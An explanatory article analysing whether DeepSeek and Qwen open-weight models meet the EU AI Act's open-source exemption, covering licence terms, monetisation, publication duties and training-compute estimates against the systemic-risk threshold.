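# The EU AI Act's open-source exemption and whether Chinese open-weight models qualify for it

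## What the exemption lifts and what a model must satisfy

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. One of its chapters covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Providers outside the EU, including Chinese ones, have the same duties as those inside it, plus one more. The Act drops some of these duties for providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence. This open-source exemption has conditions, and it is not obvious which Chinese models meet them.

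The question matters in practice because European companies already use open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and other Chinese developers. Anyone can download the trained parameters of these models and run them on their own machines. According to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese commentary that draws on Financial Times reporting, a growing number of companies in Europe and Silicon Valley use DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi for part of their work, and Siemens is integrating Qwen into its product-lifecycle software. Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. Running a model on their own servers also protects companies from suddenly losing access to it. In June 2026, one of Anthropic's frontier models briefly went offline worldwide after the US government put export controls on them.

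The Act calls a company that builds someone else's model into its own AI system a downstream provider. Whether the exemption applies determines how much documentation a downstream provider can demand from the model's developer, and whether a developer who supplies none is breaking the law. This second question has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers and restrict access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

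### The duties, lifted and kept

The official consolidated text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, sets four duties for every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Article 54 adds one more for providers outside the Union. The AI Office in the table is the Commission department that supervises these providers.

| Duty | Provision | Under the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request | Article 53(1)(a) | Lifted |
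| Give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model and meet their own obligations | Article 53(1)(b) | Lifted |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Article 53(1)(c) | Stays |
| Publish a summary of the content used for training | Article 53(1)(d) | Stays |
| Appoint an authorised representative in the EU | Article 54 | Lifted |

The copyright policy and the training-content summary are still required under the exemption. Both concern training data, and the European Commission argues in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that they remain because publishing a model's weights reveals very little about the data used to train it. The copyright policy must cover how the provider finds and respects rights reservations, the notices by which rightsholders opt out of having their works mined for data. The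 summary must follow a template from the AI Office.

A Chinese developer that qualifies for the exemption must still provide a copyright policy and a training-content summary, but it does not need a representative in the Union to answer for them. Under *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*, the AI Office can address this person or firm instead of the provider on anything to do with compliance. A representative who has reason to think that the provider is breaching its obligations must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

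Uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU places it on the market, and the developer, not the hosting site, is the provider. A developer can stay outside the Act's scope by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU. If a European company builds the model into its own system despite this exclusion and sells that system in the EU, the company becomes the model's provider, with all the duties in the table that apply to an EU firm. A company that retrains a model heavily also becomes the provider of the result. The Commission's indicative test is whether the retraining took more than a third of the original model's training compute, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

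### The licence

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) set the same two conditions in the same words. The provider must release the model under a "free and open-source licence" that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must make certain information public. Almost everything more specific comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will follow its own reading when it enforces the Act, so a provider who disagrees with the guidelines should expect to have to argue the point in court.

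On that reading, a licence must grant all four rights to qualify: access, use, modification and distribution. Access means that anyone interested can obtain the model without paying. The provider may verify users for safety or security reasons, as long as the checks don't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. Use means that the provider will not invoke its intellectual property to restrict what people do with the model or to charge them for it. Anyone must also be free to modify the model and pass it on. People who have modified it should be able to distribute their version under different terms, including closed ones, unless the original licence has a share-alike clause.

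The European Commission also lists terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to non-commercial or research use
- bans on distributing the model or its components
- restrictions that start at a certain number of users, such as a duty to seek another licence above a set number of monthly active users
- a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses

The user threshold is the restriction most likely to surprise people. It may never affect a small or medium-sized European company, which can use the model as if the licence were open. The provider still loses the exemption, because the test concerns the terms the licence offers to everyone, not their effect on a typical user. This matters for Qwen, whose releases come under several licences.

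A model can still qualify for the exemption if its licence requires users to credit the authors and keep the copyright notice. The licence may also be share-alike, meaning that anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must use the same or comparable terms.

Read literally, the guidelines contradict each other on whether a licence can restrict use for safety reasons. Under paragraph 80, the licence should allow use without any restrictions beyond attribution and share-alike, but paragraph 84 allows licensors to include safety terms that reasonably restrict use where it would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Paragraph 84 is probably best read as an exception to paragraph 80, since it would otherwise have no effect. Any such restriction must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that don't single out particular users.

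A provider with a long acceptable-use policy therefore cannot be sure that its model qualifies. A ban on using the model to develop weapons would presumably be allowed, but a ban on building competing products would not, because it protects the licensor rather than anyone's safety. Many real clauses fall between these two and would need to be assessed individually. The Court of Justice could also reject safety-based restrictions, because the Act's articles themselves contain no exception for them. A provider can avoid this uncertainty by choosing a permissive licence with no restrictions on use, such as the MIT licence that DeepSeek has adopted.

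### Monetisation

The exemption's condition on payment comes from recital 103, not from the text of Article 53(2). Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles and guide their interpretation but are not binding. The Commission takes the condition to mean that the provider may not require payment for access, use, modification or distribution, and it interprets payment broadly.

Charging for the model counts as monetisation. So does dual licensing, where academics use the model for free and companies pay, or where payment starts above a certain scale. A provider also monetises a model if it makes users buy support, training or maintenance before they can get it, or charges for a technical service the model needs to work. Hosting the model exclusively on the provider's own platform counts too if the provider charges for access or shows paid advertisements there.

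The exemption allows a provider to sell support, extra tools or a premium version with advanced features, provided that nobody has to buy them and the open model remains freely usable. This part of the monetisation test matters most for Chinese developers. A company that publishes its weights for free download and also sells access to the same model through its own cloud is not the model's exclusive host and does not oblige anyone to pay. Based on the European Commission's examples, that business model looks compatible with the exemption.

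If people can only get or use a model by letting the provider process their personal data, the Commission treats this like payment, unless the processing serves only the model's security and brings no commercial gain. Checking who downloads a model can therefore be a legitimate security measure or can disqualify the model from the exemption, depending on what the provider does with the information. A free chatbot that collects user data doesn't disqualify the model if the same weights are available elsewhere without that requirement. The Commission also considers monetisation absent in transactions between microenterprises, but companies such as Alibaba are too large to benefit from this.

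### What the provider must publish

Besides using a qualifying licence, the provider must publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and use. The information must be clear and specific enough for people to access, run, modify and distribute the model.

Information on use should cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities and limitations. It should also cover the technical means for integrating the model into an AI system, such as instructions, tools and infrastructure, and the right configuration where relevant. An open-weight release with a model card and a technical report would usually contain most of this, but weights with only a few lines of description might not. A provider that reports benchmark scores but not limitations omits information that the Commission expressly asks for.

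The list does not include training data or training code. *Open Source and AI*, by the French open-source consultancy inno3, describes this as a minimalist definition that guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical possibility of replicating the model. That is a fair criticism of how the Act uses the word "open-source". Leaving out training data also makes the exemption much easier to obtain, since hardly any large developer, Chinese or Western, would release its full training data. The public gets the summary of training content instead.

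### Why the exemption stops at systemic risk

Unlike the earlier conditions, which depend on choices the provider makes at release, the last condition depends on the model itself. Under Article 53(2), the exemption does not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, whatever their licence. The Act uses this class for models that match the most advanced ones in capability or impact.

The exemption reflects recital 102, under which openly licensed models can contribute to research, innovation and growth, and a provider that publishes weights, architecture and usage information has already achieved a high level of transparency. Requiring that provider to write transparency documents as well would add little. But if a model may present a systemic risk, transparency and an open licence are not "a sufficient reason to exclude compliance" with the Act (recital 104, as reproduced in *Recital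 104* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

This explanation makes sense for the heavier duties on systemic-risk models. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack, and publishing the weights does none of this. The explanation is weaker for the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative, which also return even though the model is just as transparent as before. The authorities probably want test results and a reachable contact for a dangerous model, which a public download page does not provide.

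The European Commission's *Article 51* text sets out two routes into the class. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The law presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, or FLOP. The second is designation by the Commission, which can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Designation needs no minimum compute, so a model below the threshold can still be designated, and the word "impact" allows the Commission to consider more than the model's capabilities.

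The compute route relies on self-reporting. A provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks, after its model crosses the threshold or after it becomes known that it will. Notification can therefore be due before training has finished or even begun, because developers allocate compute in advance and are expected to estimate the total before the main training run. The Commission wants the estimate to two significant figures, with an explanation of the method. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider, and the obligations apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

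A provider may contest the presumption when it notifies. It has to show that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, most naturally by using benchmark results to show that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It can't argue that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because in the Commission's view such a model still poses risks that need continuous management. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the model is no longer classified as presenting systemic risks. If the Commission has designated a model based on equivalent capabilities or impact, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

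The Commission doesn't tie high-impact capabilities to a fixed level and expects that level to rise as models improve. The provider of a model only slightly over 10^25 FLOP that trails the leaders by a wide margin might therefore have a decent case for removing it from the systemic-risk category, but would still have to notify the Commission and make that case.

### Counting the compute

For some large language models of the dense type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a token is a word or a fragment of one), the guidelines' annex offers a short approximation:

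C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P the total number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six counts roughly two operations per parameter to run each token through the network and four to work back through it and calculate the corrections. One of the annex's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

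DeepSeek's large models are not dense, and neither are several of Qwen's. They are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, the active parameters. The annex has no separate formula for these. It does have a more general rule, under which compute equals the number of passes through the network multiplied by the operations in each pass. Parameters that a token never touches add almost no operations, so the natural version for a mixture of experts is:

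C ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Counting only active parameters is an inference from the general rule, not a formula the Commission has published, but it can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For example, suppose a model has one trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. The result is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP using active parameters, well below the threshold, but 9 × 10^25 using total parameters, nine times the threshold. The larger figure includes operations that no chip performed, which seems inconsistent with a threshold that the Act defines by "computation used".

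Both formulas cover only training passes, but the threshold applies to cumulative compute. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. If the provider generated synthetic training data and has not made it publicly accessible, the compute used to generate it counts too, even for discarded samples. A developer who generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. If a model starts from an earlier model's weights, the compute used to produce those weights also counts. The general rule also seems to cover the compute used to generate text during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its scores. All operations count equally regardless of numerical precision, so using cheaper, low-precision arithmetic does not reduce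 the total.

The official compute figure excludes items such as evaluations and red-teaming, failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and the training of separate reward models. When a developer distils a larger parent model into a smaller one, the figure also excludes the compute used to train the parent, so a capable distilled model can have a low official figure.

Providers can instead work from hardware records, multiplying the number of chips by running time, peak speed and average utilisation. Whatever the method, the Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in the provider's best judgement, so a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could actually be just over the threshold. Outsiders usually know only the published parameter and token counts, so the formula gives them a figure closer to a minimum than to the cumulative total.

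### Dates, and what changed in 2026

The duties for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. The article on fines applies a year later, from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps this date.

That last date may also apply to some later releases, because the European Commission treats everything a provider does after a model's large pre-training run as part of the same model's life. On this view, an update released in 2026 and built on a base model from early 2025 would still count as the old model and keep the later deadline. The compute used for the update would also count toward the old model's total.

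Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate models itself and order a recall. The Commission's AI Office has so far relied on technical dialogues with companies and will use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, which summarises answers from the office. Downstream providers can report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55 through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

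The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It delayed many obligations for high-risk AI systems, banned further practices and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). It did not change the exemption. The official consolidated versions of Articles 51 and 53 show no amendments, and the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, although the Commission can change it by delegated act. The guidelines of July 2025 also appear unchanged. That September, *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) described the exemption with the same three duties covered and models with systemic risk still excluded.

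## DeepSeek: the MIT licence and the compute threshold

DeepSeek's licences have become simpler over time. The company released the code for V3, its large base model, under the MIT licence and the weights under its own DeepSeek License Agreement. When it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025, it announced that the model was "now MIT licensed", as a contributor noted in *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum. V4, released in April 2026, is also under the MIT licence.

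### From DeepSeek's own licence to MIT

The original V3 weights, released under the older agreement, might qualify for the exemption, but nobody can be sure. Clause 5 of the agreement, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, forbids the uses on an attached list, allows use "only for lawful purposes" and requires licensees to hold their own users to these terms. Every item on the list would have to pass the Commission's test for safety restrictions. If one fails, the requirement to hold users to the terms becomes a second problem, because it also binds people who release modified versions.

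MIT leaves much less to argue about:

| MIT licence | Commission's test |
|---|---|
| Grants permission "free of charge, to any person obtaining a copy" | Access without payment |
| Allows use "without restriction" | Use |
| Allows people to "modify, merge" | Modification |
| Allows people to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies | Distribution, including on closed terms |
| Requires copies to keep the copyright and permission notice | Attribution, which the Commission allows |
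| Disclaims warranties and liability | Restricts none of the four rights |

The MIT licence has no user threshold, unlike some of Qwen's licences, and no list of forbidden uses. The only right it doesn't fully secure is access, because it benefits people who already have a copy but doesn't oblige DeepSeek to supply one. However, DeepSeek offers the V4-Pro weights for free download on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models.

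In the V4 technical documentation, DeepSeek (2026) states that the MIT licence covers both the weights and the code, and calls it "a free and open-source license". This description is correct and uses the Act's own phrase, though it has no legal force.

The April models were previews. On 13 August 2026 DeepSeek replaced V4-Pro with an official release, and the model card in DeepInfra's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* again lists the MIT licence. Some hosts add their own terms. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) lists an NVIDIA agreement as the terms governing use and the MIT licence as additional information. This affects NVIDIA's customers but not DeepSeek's claim to the exemption, which depends on the terms DeepSeek itself offers.

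### Paid access and personal data

Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave an early legal reading of R1 in the CSIS paper *DeepSeek*. Caroli thought R1's licence and published information seemed to meet the wording of Article 53(2). But recital 103 treats the use of personal data as monetisation unless it serves only the software's security, compatibility or interoperability, and DeepSeek's privacy policy also allowed the company to use data to meet its legal obligations or perform tasks in the public interest. Caroli concluded that R1 might not qualify for the exemption, depending on how much weight the AI Office gave to the recitals.

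The Commission's later guidelines weaken this objection considerably, since they count only data that people must hand over to get or use the model. DeepSeek's privacy policy applies to its app and online services, and a company that runs R1 on its own servers sends DeepSeek no data. The app may well have a data-protection problem (Italy blocked it within days of its release), but that falls under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law.

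DeepSeek's paid API, which gives customers access to models on its servers, doesn't count as monetisation either, because nobody needs it to use the model. Anyone can download the weights, and other companies sell access to the model independently of DeepSeek. DeepInfra, for example, charges $1.30 per million input tokens and $2.60 per million output tokens for the August version.

### What DeepSeek publishes with V4

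DeepSeek's technical documentation is eight pages long. It covers the model's architecture, parameter counts, context length of one million tokens, three reasoning modes and intended uses, which are everyday question answering and general agent tasks. It refers readers to the model card on Hugging Face for integration, hardware and software. The documentation's phrase about the "technical means" required to integrate the model into AI systems follows the Commission's guidelines almost word for word, so DeepSeek presumably wrote it with the Act in mind.

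V4-Pro's documentation covers integration and capabilities well. The Hugging Face page has commands for running the model with several common tools, including Transformers and vLLM, and DeepSeek's model card describes the architecture and training and reports benchmark results.

DeepSeek's disclosure is weakest on limitations, which the technical documentation has no section on. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, does have one, and its introduction acknowledges that V4-Pro trails the leading closed models by about three to six months in reasoning, and that the smaller V4-Flash falls behind on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. The guidelines don't require everything to be in one document, so the three documents together probably meet the minimum.

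These are mostly limits on performance, though, and safety weaknesses would matter at least as much to a company building a product. According to CSIS, the security firm Enkrypt AI found R1 to be 11 times more vulnerable to producing harmful content than OpenAI's o1. The V4 technical documentation contains no safety test results. The Commission asks for "limitations" without defining them, and a strict regulator could object to the lack of safety information.

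### The copyright policy and the training summary

Even if V4 is exempt, DeepSeek still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Both are due now for V4. V3 and R1 were on the market before August 2025, so DeepSeek has until 2 August 2027 to comply for them. It won't have to retrain them. Where information about old training data is missing or too burdensome to retrieve, the European Commission will accept a gap if the provider discloses and justifies it.

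The later date may cover more than V3 and R1. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that V3.1 and V3.2 also used the V3 design. The Commission's test is whether they came from the same large pre-training run. V3.2 apparently did, since a secondary technical comparison, *DeepSeek V4*, lists the model's training data as V3's 14.8 trillion tokens plus 0.94 trillion in continued pre-training. V4 is a new architecture that DeepSeek trained from scratch, so the later date can't apply to it.

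DeepSeek's account of V4's training data takes up little more than a page. It names two sources for pre-training, public information from the internet and datasets licensed from third parties. For later training it adds question-and-answer pairs, a small portion of which may come from user input. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* asks for much more:

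- the main public datasets by name
- the crawlers the provider used and when they collected data
- the most heavily scraped internet domains
- any synthetic data
- how the provider respected copyright opt-outs

DeepSeek names no dataset, crawler or domain in its account, and promises strict compliance with intellectual property law without explaining how. Much of the text isn't specific to V4, since Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the same sentences about public and licensed data in its assessment of DeepSeek's earlier models. Stanford gave DeepSeek zero for disclosing how it acquires data, and found no crawler name. Without that name, website owners can't block DeepSeek's crawler specifically. The Act requires a copyright policy but not its publication, so DeepSeek may have a better one internally.

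*GPAI Training Transparency*, by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 public summaries of training content published by providers and grades 64 of them for transparency and for usefulness. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains the grading method and how the duty to publish these summaries is meant to help people exercise their copyright and data-protection rights.

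| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | C+ | C |
| Hy3 | Tencent | C+ | C |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | ByteDance | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| GPT-6 Astra (for comparison) | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |

Only Midjourney's models and Microsoft's Phi-4 have a lower transparency grade than DeepSeek-V4. On usefulness, DeepSeek scores no lower than OpenAI, and the other Chinese developers in the table score as high or higher. When enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most of the public summaries it assessed lacked enough detail to act on.

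No Alibaba model appears among the lab's graded summaries, the summaries awaiting a grade, or the 46 models it considers to be missing a summary. That last list is preliminary and contains no Chinese models, so absence from it doesn't mean a provider has complied.

Measured against the template, DeepSeek's account looks inadequate, though the lab's D+ is not a legal finding and the AI Office might accept a summary that the lab rates poorly. An inadequate summary wouldn't disqualify V4 from the exemption, whose conditions don't include the summary, but it would be a separate breach that can lead to a fine.

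### V4-Pro against the compute threshold

V4's licence and published information put it in a good position to qualify for the exemption, but V4-Pro's size is a harder problem. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, called it an open question whether V4-Pro exceeds the compute threshold, because DeepSeek had not disclosed the model's training compute and an estimate from the research group Epoch AI was still pending.

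DeepSeek has, however, published enough for a first estimate. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter, each token takes about 2.94 × 10^11 FLOP, so the model would reach 10^25 FLOP at about 34 trillion tokens, one trillion more than it was trained on.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training FLOP | Share of threshold |
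|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (base of R1) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| V3.2 | 37 billion | 15.7 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 35% |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |

V4-Pro needs only about 3% more compute to cross the line, and the formula leaves out several things that count.

One is part of pre-training itself. The formula covers only arithmetic that involves parameters, but a language model also compares each token with earlier ones in the text. The dimensions in DeepSeek's report allow a rough count. In about 30 of V4-Pro's 61 layers, each token draws on up to 1,152 stored entries through 128 attention heads of 512 dimensions each. The extra cost per training token is then about:

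12 × 1,152 × 128 × 512 × 30 ≈ 2.7 × 10^10 FLOP

(The 12 is four operations in the forward pass and eight in the backward pass.) That is about 9% on top of the formula's figure. The share is lower early in training, when sequences are shorter. About 2% may also come off, because the 49 billion probably includes a token lookup table that involves almost no arithmetic. Neither DeepSeek nor the Commission has published this estimate, but it suggests that pre-training alone could have reached the threshold.

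Post-training, which turns a base model into a usable assistant, also uses compute. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then merged them into one model by distillation, in which the final model writes answers and learns from the specialists' predictions how to improve them. *DeepSeek V4* reports that post-training for V3.2 used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training, and projects a comparable scale for V4. Another 10% would bring V4-Pro to about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, even without the correction above.

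But not all of the post-training compute necessarily counts. DeepSeek's specialist models look like the parent models whose training the Commission leaves out of the total. The final model's training does count, as does the compute it uses to generate text for that training, if DeepSeek keeps the text private. With a 10% post-training budget, V4-Pro would cross the threshold if just under a third of the post-training counted. Cost is also an imperfect guide to FLOP, since chips usually perform fewer operations per hour when generating text than in pre-training.

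Private synthetic data could also close the gap. DeepSeek added "agentic data" (examples of models carrying out tasks) to V4's training, but hasn't disclosed how much of it came from other models. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, which is about 9.8 × 10^10 FLOP for a model of V4-Pro's size. About three trillion generated tokens would therefore be enough, including any that were discarded. Any further training for the August release also counts. That version kept the preview's architecture but has much stronger agentic capabilities.

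Together, these items make it more likely than not that V4-Pro took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek could defend a figure of 9.7 × 10^24 as within the Commission's 30% error tolerance, but it would have to explain why it left out post-training. No notification by DeepSeek or designation by the Commission appears to be public. The AI Office can ask for the figures. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent providers its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026.

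If V4-Pro is over the compute threshold, it loses the exemption despite its MIT licence, but DeepSeek would have a reasonable case for getting the systemic-risk classification lifted. NIST, the US standards institute, gave V4-Pro an overall score of 800, against 1,260 for GPT-5.5 and 749 for the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini. On NIST's own software engineering test, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. In competition mathematics, V4-Pro came close to GPT-5.5. These results support the argument that V4-Pro doesn't match the most advanced models, but DeepSeek would have to notify the Commission to make that argument.

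V4-Flash, by contrast, would need four times its pre-training compute to reach the threshold, and no plausible amount of post-training would come close to making up the difference. The Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model, but that would be an odd choice while stronger open models remain undesignated. Unless that happens, V4-Flash most likely qualifies for the exemption, and a European company that builds on it has no right under Article 53 to demand more documentation than DeepSeek has published.

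## Qwen: which of its licences meet the conditions

Each release of Alibaba's Qwen models needs its own assessment, because the company has used at least five sets of terms for them. In August 2026 it released two models two days apart, one of which probably qualifies for the exemption, while the other probably does not, because of both its licence and its compute. The project's GitHub page gives no licence for the series as a whole, and Qwen refers readers to the licence file that comes with each set of weights.

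### The 100-million-user limit and Apache 2.0

The earliest open Qwen models had a condition that the Commission would later rule out. When Alibaba released Qwen-7B in 2023, companies with more than 100 million monthly active users needed its permission to use the model, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's cloud computing unit debuts two open-source AI language models*. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), which covers the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, keeps this limit in section 4. Anyone who uses the model commercially in a product that exceeds the limit must request a licence, and can't exercise any rights under the agreement until Alibaba agrees.

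That is almost exactly the Commission's example of a disqualifying restriction, so Qwen2.5-72B doesn't qualify. The agreement also doesn't fix a date for counting users, so a company that starts well below the limit could lose its rights by growing.

Most of the other terms are harmless. People may modify the model and release their versions on their own terms, as long as they pass on a copy of the agreement and keep a notice. Anyone who uses the model or its outputs to train another model for release must put "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the documentation, which is close to ordinary attribution. A harsher clause ends all rights to use the model for any licensee who sues anyone on the ground that the model infringes the licensee's intellectual property. A European publisher that sued Alibaba on suspicion of training Qwen2.5-72B on the publisher's books would have to stop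 using the model the day it filed suit.

Alibaba released this model before August 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to comply with the duties that an open licence would have exempted it from.

Alibaba also released a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model under a research licence that excludes commercial use. The Commission expressly rules out such licences.

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence with none of these limits. Many Qwen3 models were released under it, according to Wallstreetcn's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, and so was Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released on 14 August 2026. The licence lets anyone use, modify, distribute and sell the model, including in closed products. People who pass the model on must include the licence text, keep existing notices and mark the files they have changed. Apache 2.0 also has a clause on lawsuits, but it ends only the patent licence,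 and only for people who sue over patents in the licensed work. None of its terms are on the Commission's list of disqualifying terms, so these releases have the same licensing status as DeepSeek's MIT models.

### The licences of August 2026

In early August, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan by Alibaba to take a share of what large commercial users earn from its next open Qwen model. Alibaba already charged customers who ran its models on Alibaba Cloud, but those who ran the open models in their own data centres generally paid nothing. According to TNW's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model*, the company was copying Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, which can ask partners with more than $20 million in annual sales for up to 30% of revenue. Alibaba had not yet settled on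 a percentage.

A few days later it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first model of its top tier that anyone can download. The custom licence allows people to copy, modify, distribute and host the model, and even to sell derivatives. Wallstreetcn sets out two conditions:

- A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently show the model's name in its interface.
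- A company that runs a "model as a service" or "AI work assistant" business needs a separate licence before commercial use if its group's revenue exceeds $50 million over 12 consecutive months.

The second threshold counts the whole group's revenue, even if none of it comes from Qwen. The requirement doesn't apply to internal use or to certain single-purpose tools, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026).

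Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a much smaller model that previews the architecture of Qwen4, has stricter terms. Its licence, the Qwen Community License 1.0, has the same display requirement and also requires these two kinds of business to get a separate licence. It has no $50 million threshold, so even a two-person start-up that hosts models for customers needs permission.

The licence defines "model as a service" as giving third parties access to a language model in a way that lets them meaningfully control the inputs, parameters or training data. Selling API access is the obvious example. It defines an "AI work assistant" as an independent product designed mainly for coding or office work, and gives Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. Translation tools, shopping assistants and AI features inside other products don't count.

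The clause depends on what business a company is in, not on what it does with the model, so it covers more uses than hosting and office software. A company needs a separate licence for any commercial use of Flash-Next beyond internal use if it or any of its affiliates runs one of the two businesses. For example, a telecoms group with a subsidiary that sells access to language models could use Flash-Next to sort customer complaints for its own staff, since that is internal. It would need a separate licence from Alibaba to let the model answer the complaints, because the allowance for internal use ends once third parties receive the model's outputs.

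Both licences fail under the Commission's reading. Its list of disqualifying terms includes requiring a separate commercial licence for specific uses, which Alibaba's clause does. The Max licence also has a scale threshold, though it is based on revenue instead of users. The exception for safety terms doesn't apply, since reselling access to a model isn't dangerous in itself and the clause protects Alibaba's own businesses.

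TNW's *Qwen4’s architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (26 August 2026) warned that Flash-Next's licence may not qualify, citing Article 53(2), recital 103 and Alibaba's plan to charge large users. The monetisation point is uncertain, because the Community License names no price and Alibaba could in theory grant every separate licence for free. But the licence fails on the right to use the model, because some businesses need Alibaba's agreement before they can use it commercially, whether or not Alibaba charges them.

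### Whether showing the model's name is attribution

The duty to display the model's name is harder to classify. The Commission allows a licence to require credit, but it disqualifies licences that restrict use above a certain number of users. The duty to credit Qwen on screen resembles both kinds of term, because it applies only once a product has 100 million users.

Alibaba's attribution clause could reasonably be called a restriction, because it requires a company to change the interface of its own product even if it never distributes the model. Ordinary attribution is only a few lines in a file included with copies of the model. Some large companies would also rather not tell every customer whose model they use.

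On the other hand, nobody has to ask permission or pay, and a company that shows the name keeps all its rights. The Commission's example of a restriction based on scale is a duty to obtain another licence, which is a much heavier burden. The threshold also spares small companies, and it would be odd for Alibaba to lose the exemption for that if it may require everyone to show the name. The licence database ScanCode LicenseDB makes a similar distinction, classing Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which adds only a display duty to MIT, as "Permissive" and the 2024 Qwen agreement as "Proprietary Free".

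The attribution reading is more convincing, so a licence whose only unusual term is a display requirement would probably qualify. A provider who wanted certainty would still leave that term out. The separate-licence clause disqualifies Qwen3.8-Max and Flash-Next under either reading.

### Alibaba's best argument

Alibaba could challenge the Commission's reading. Article 53(2) mentions no thresholds, and nearly everyone who downloads either model can use, modify and distribute it without paying. The list of disqualifying terms comes from guidelines that don't bind the Court of Justice.

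Alibaba could also appeal to the exemption's purpose, which rests partly on the transparency of openly released models. The hosting clause does not make Qwen3.8-Max any less transparent. If transparency were the only reason for the exemption, it would be hard to explain why a cloud company's contract with Alibaba should matter.

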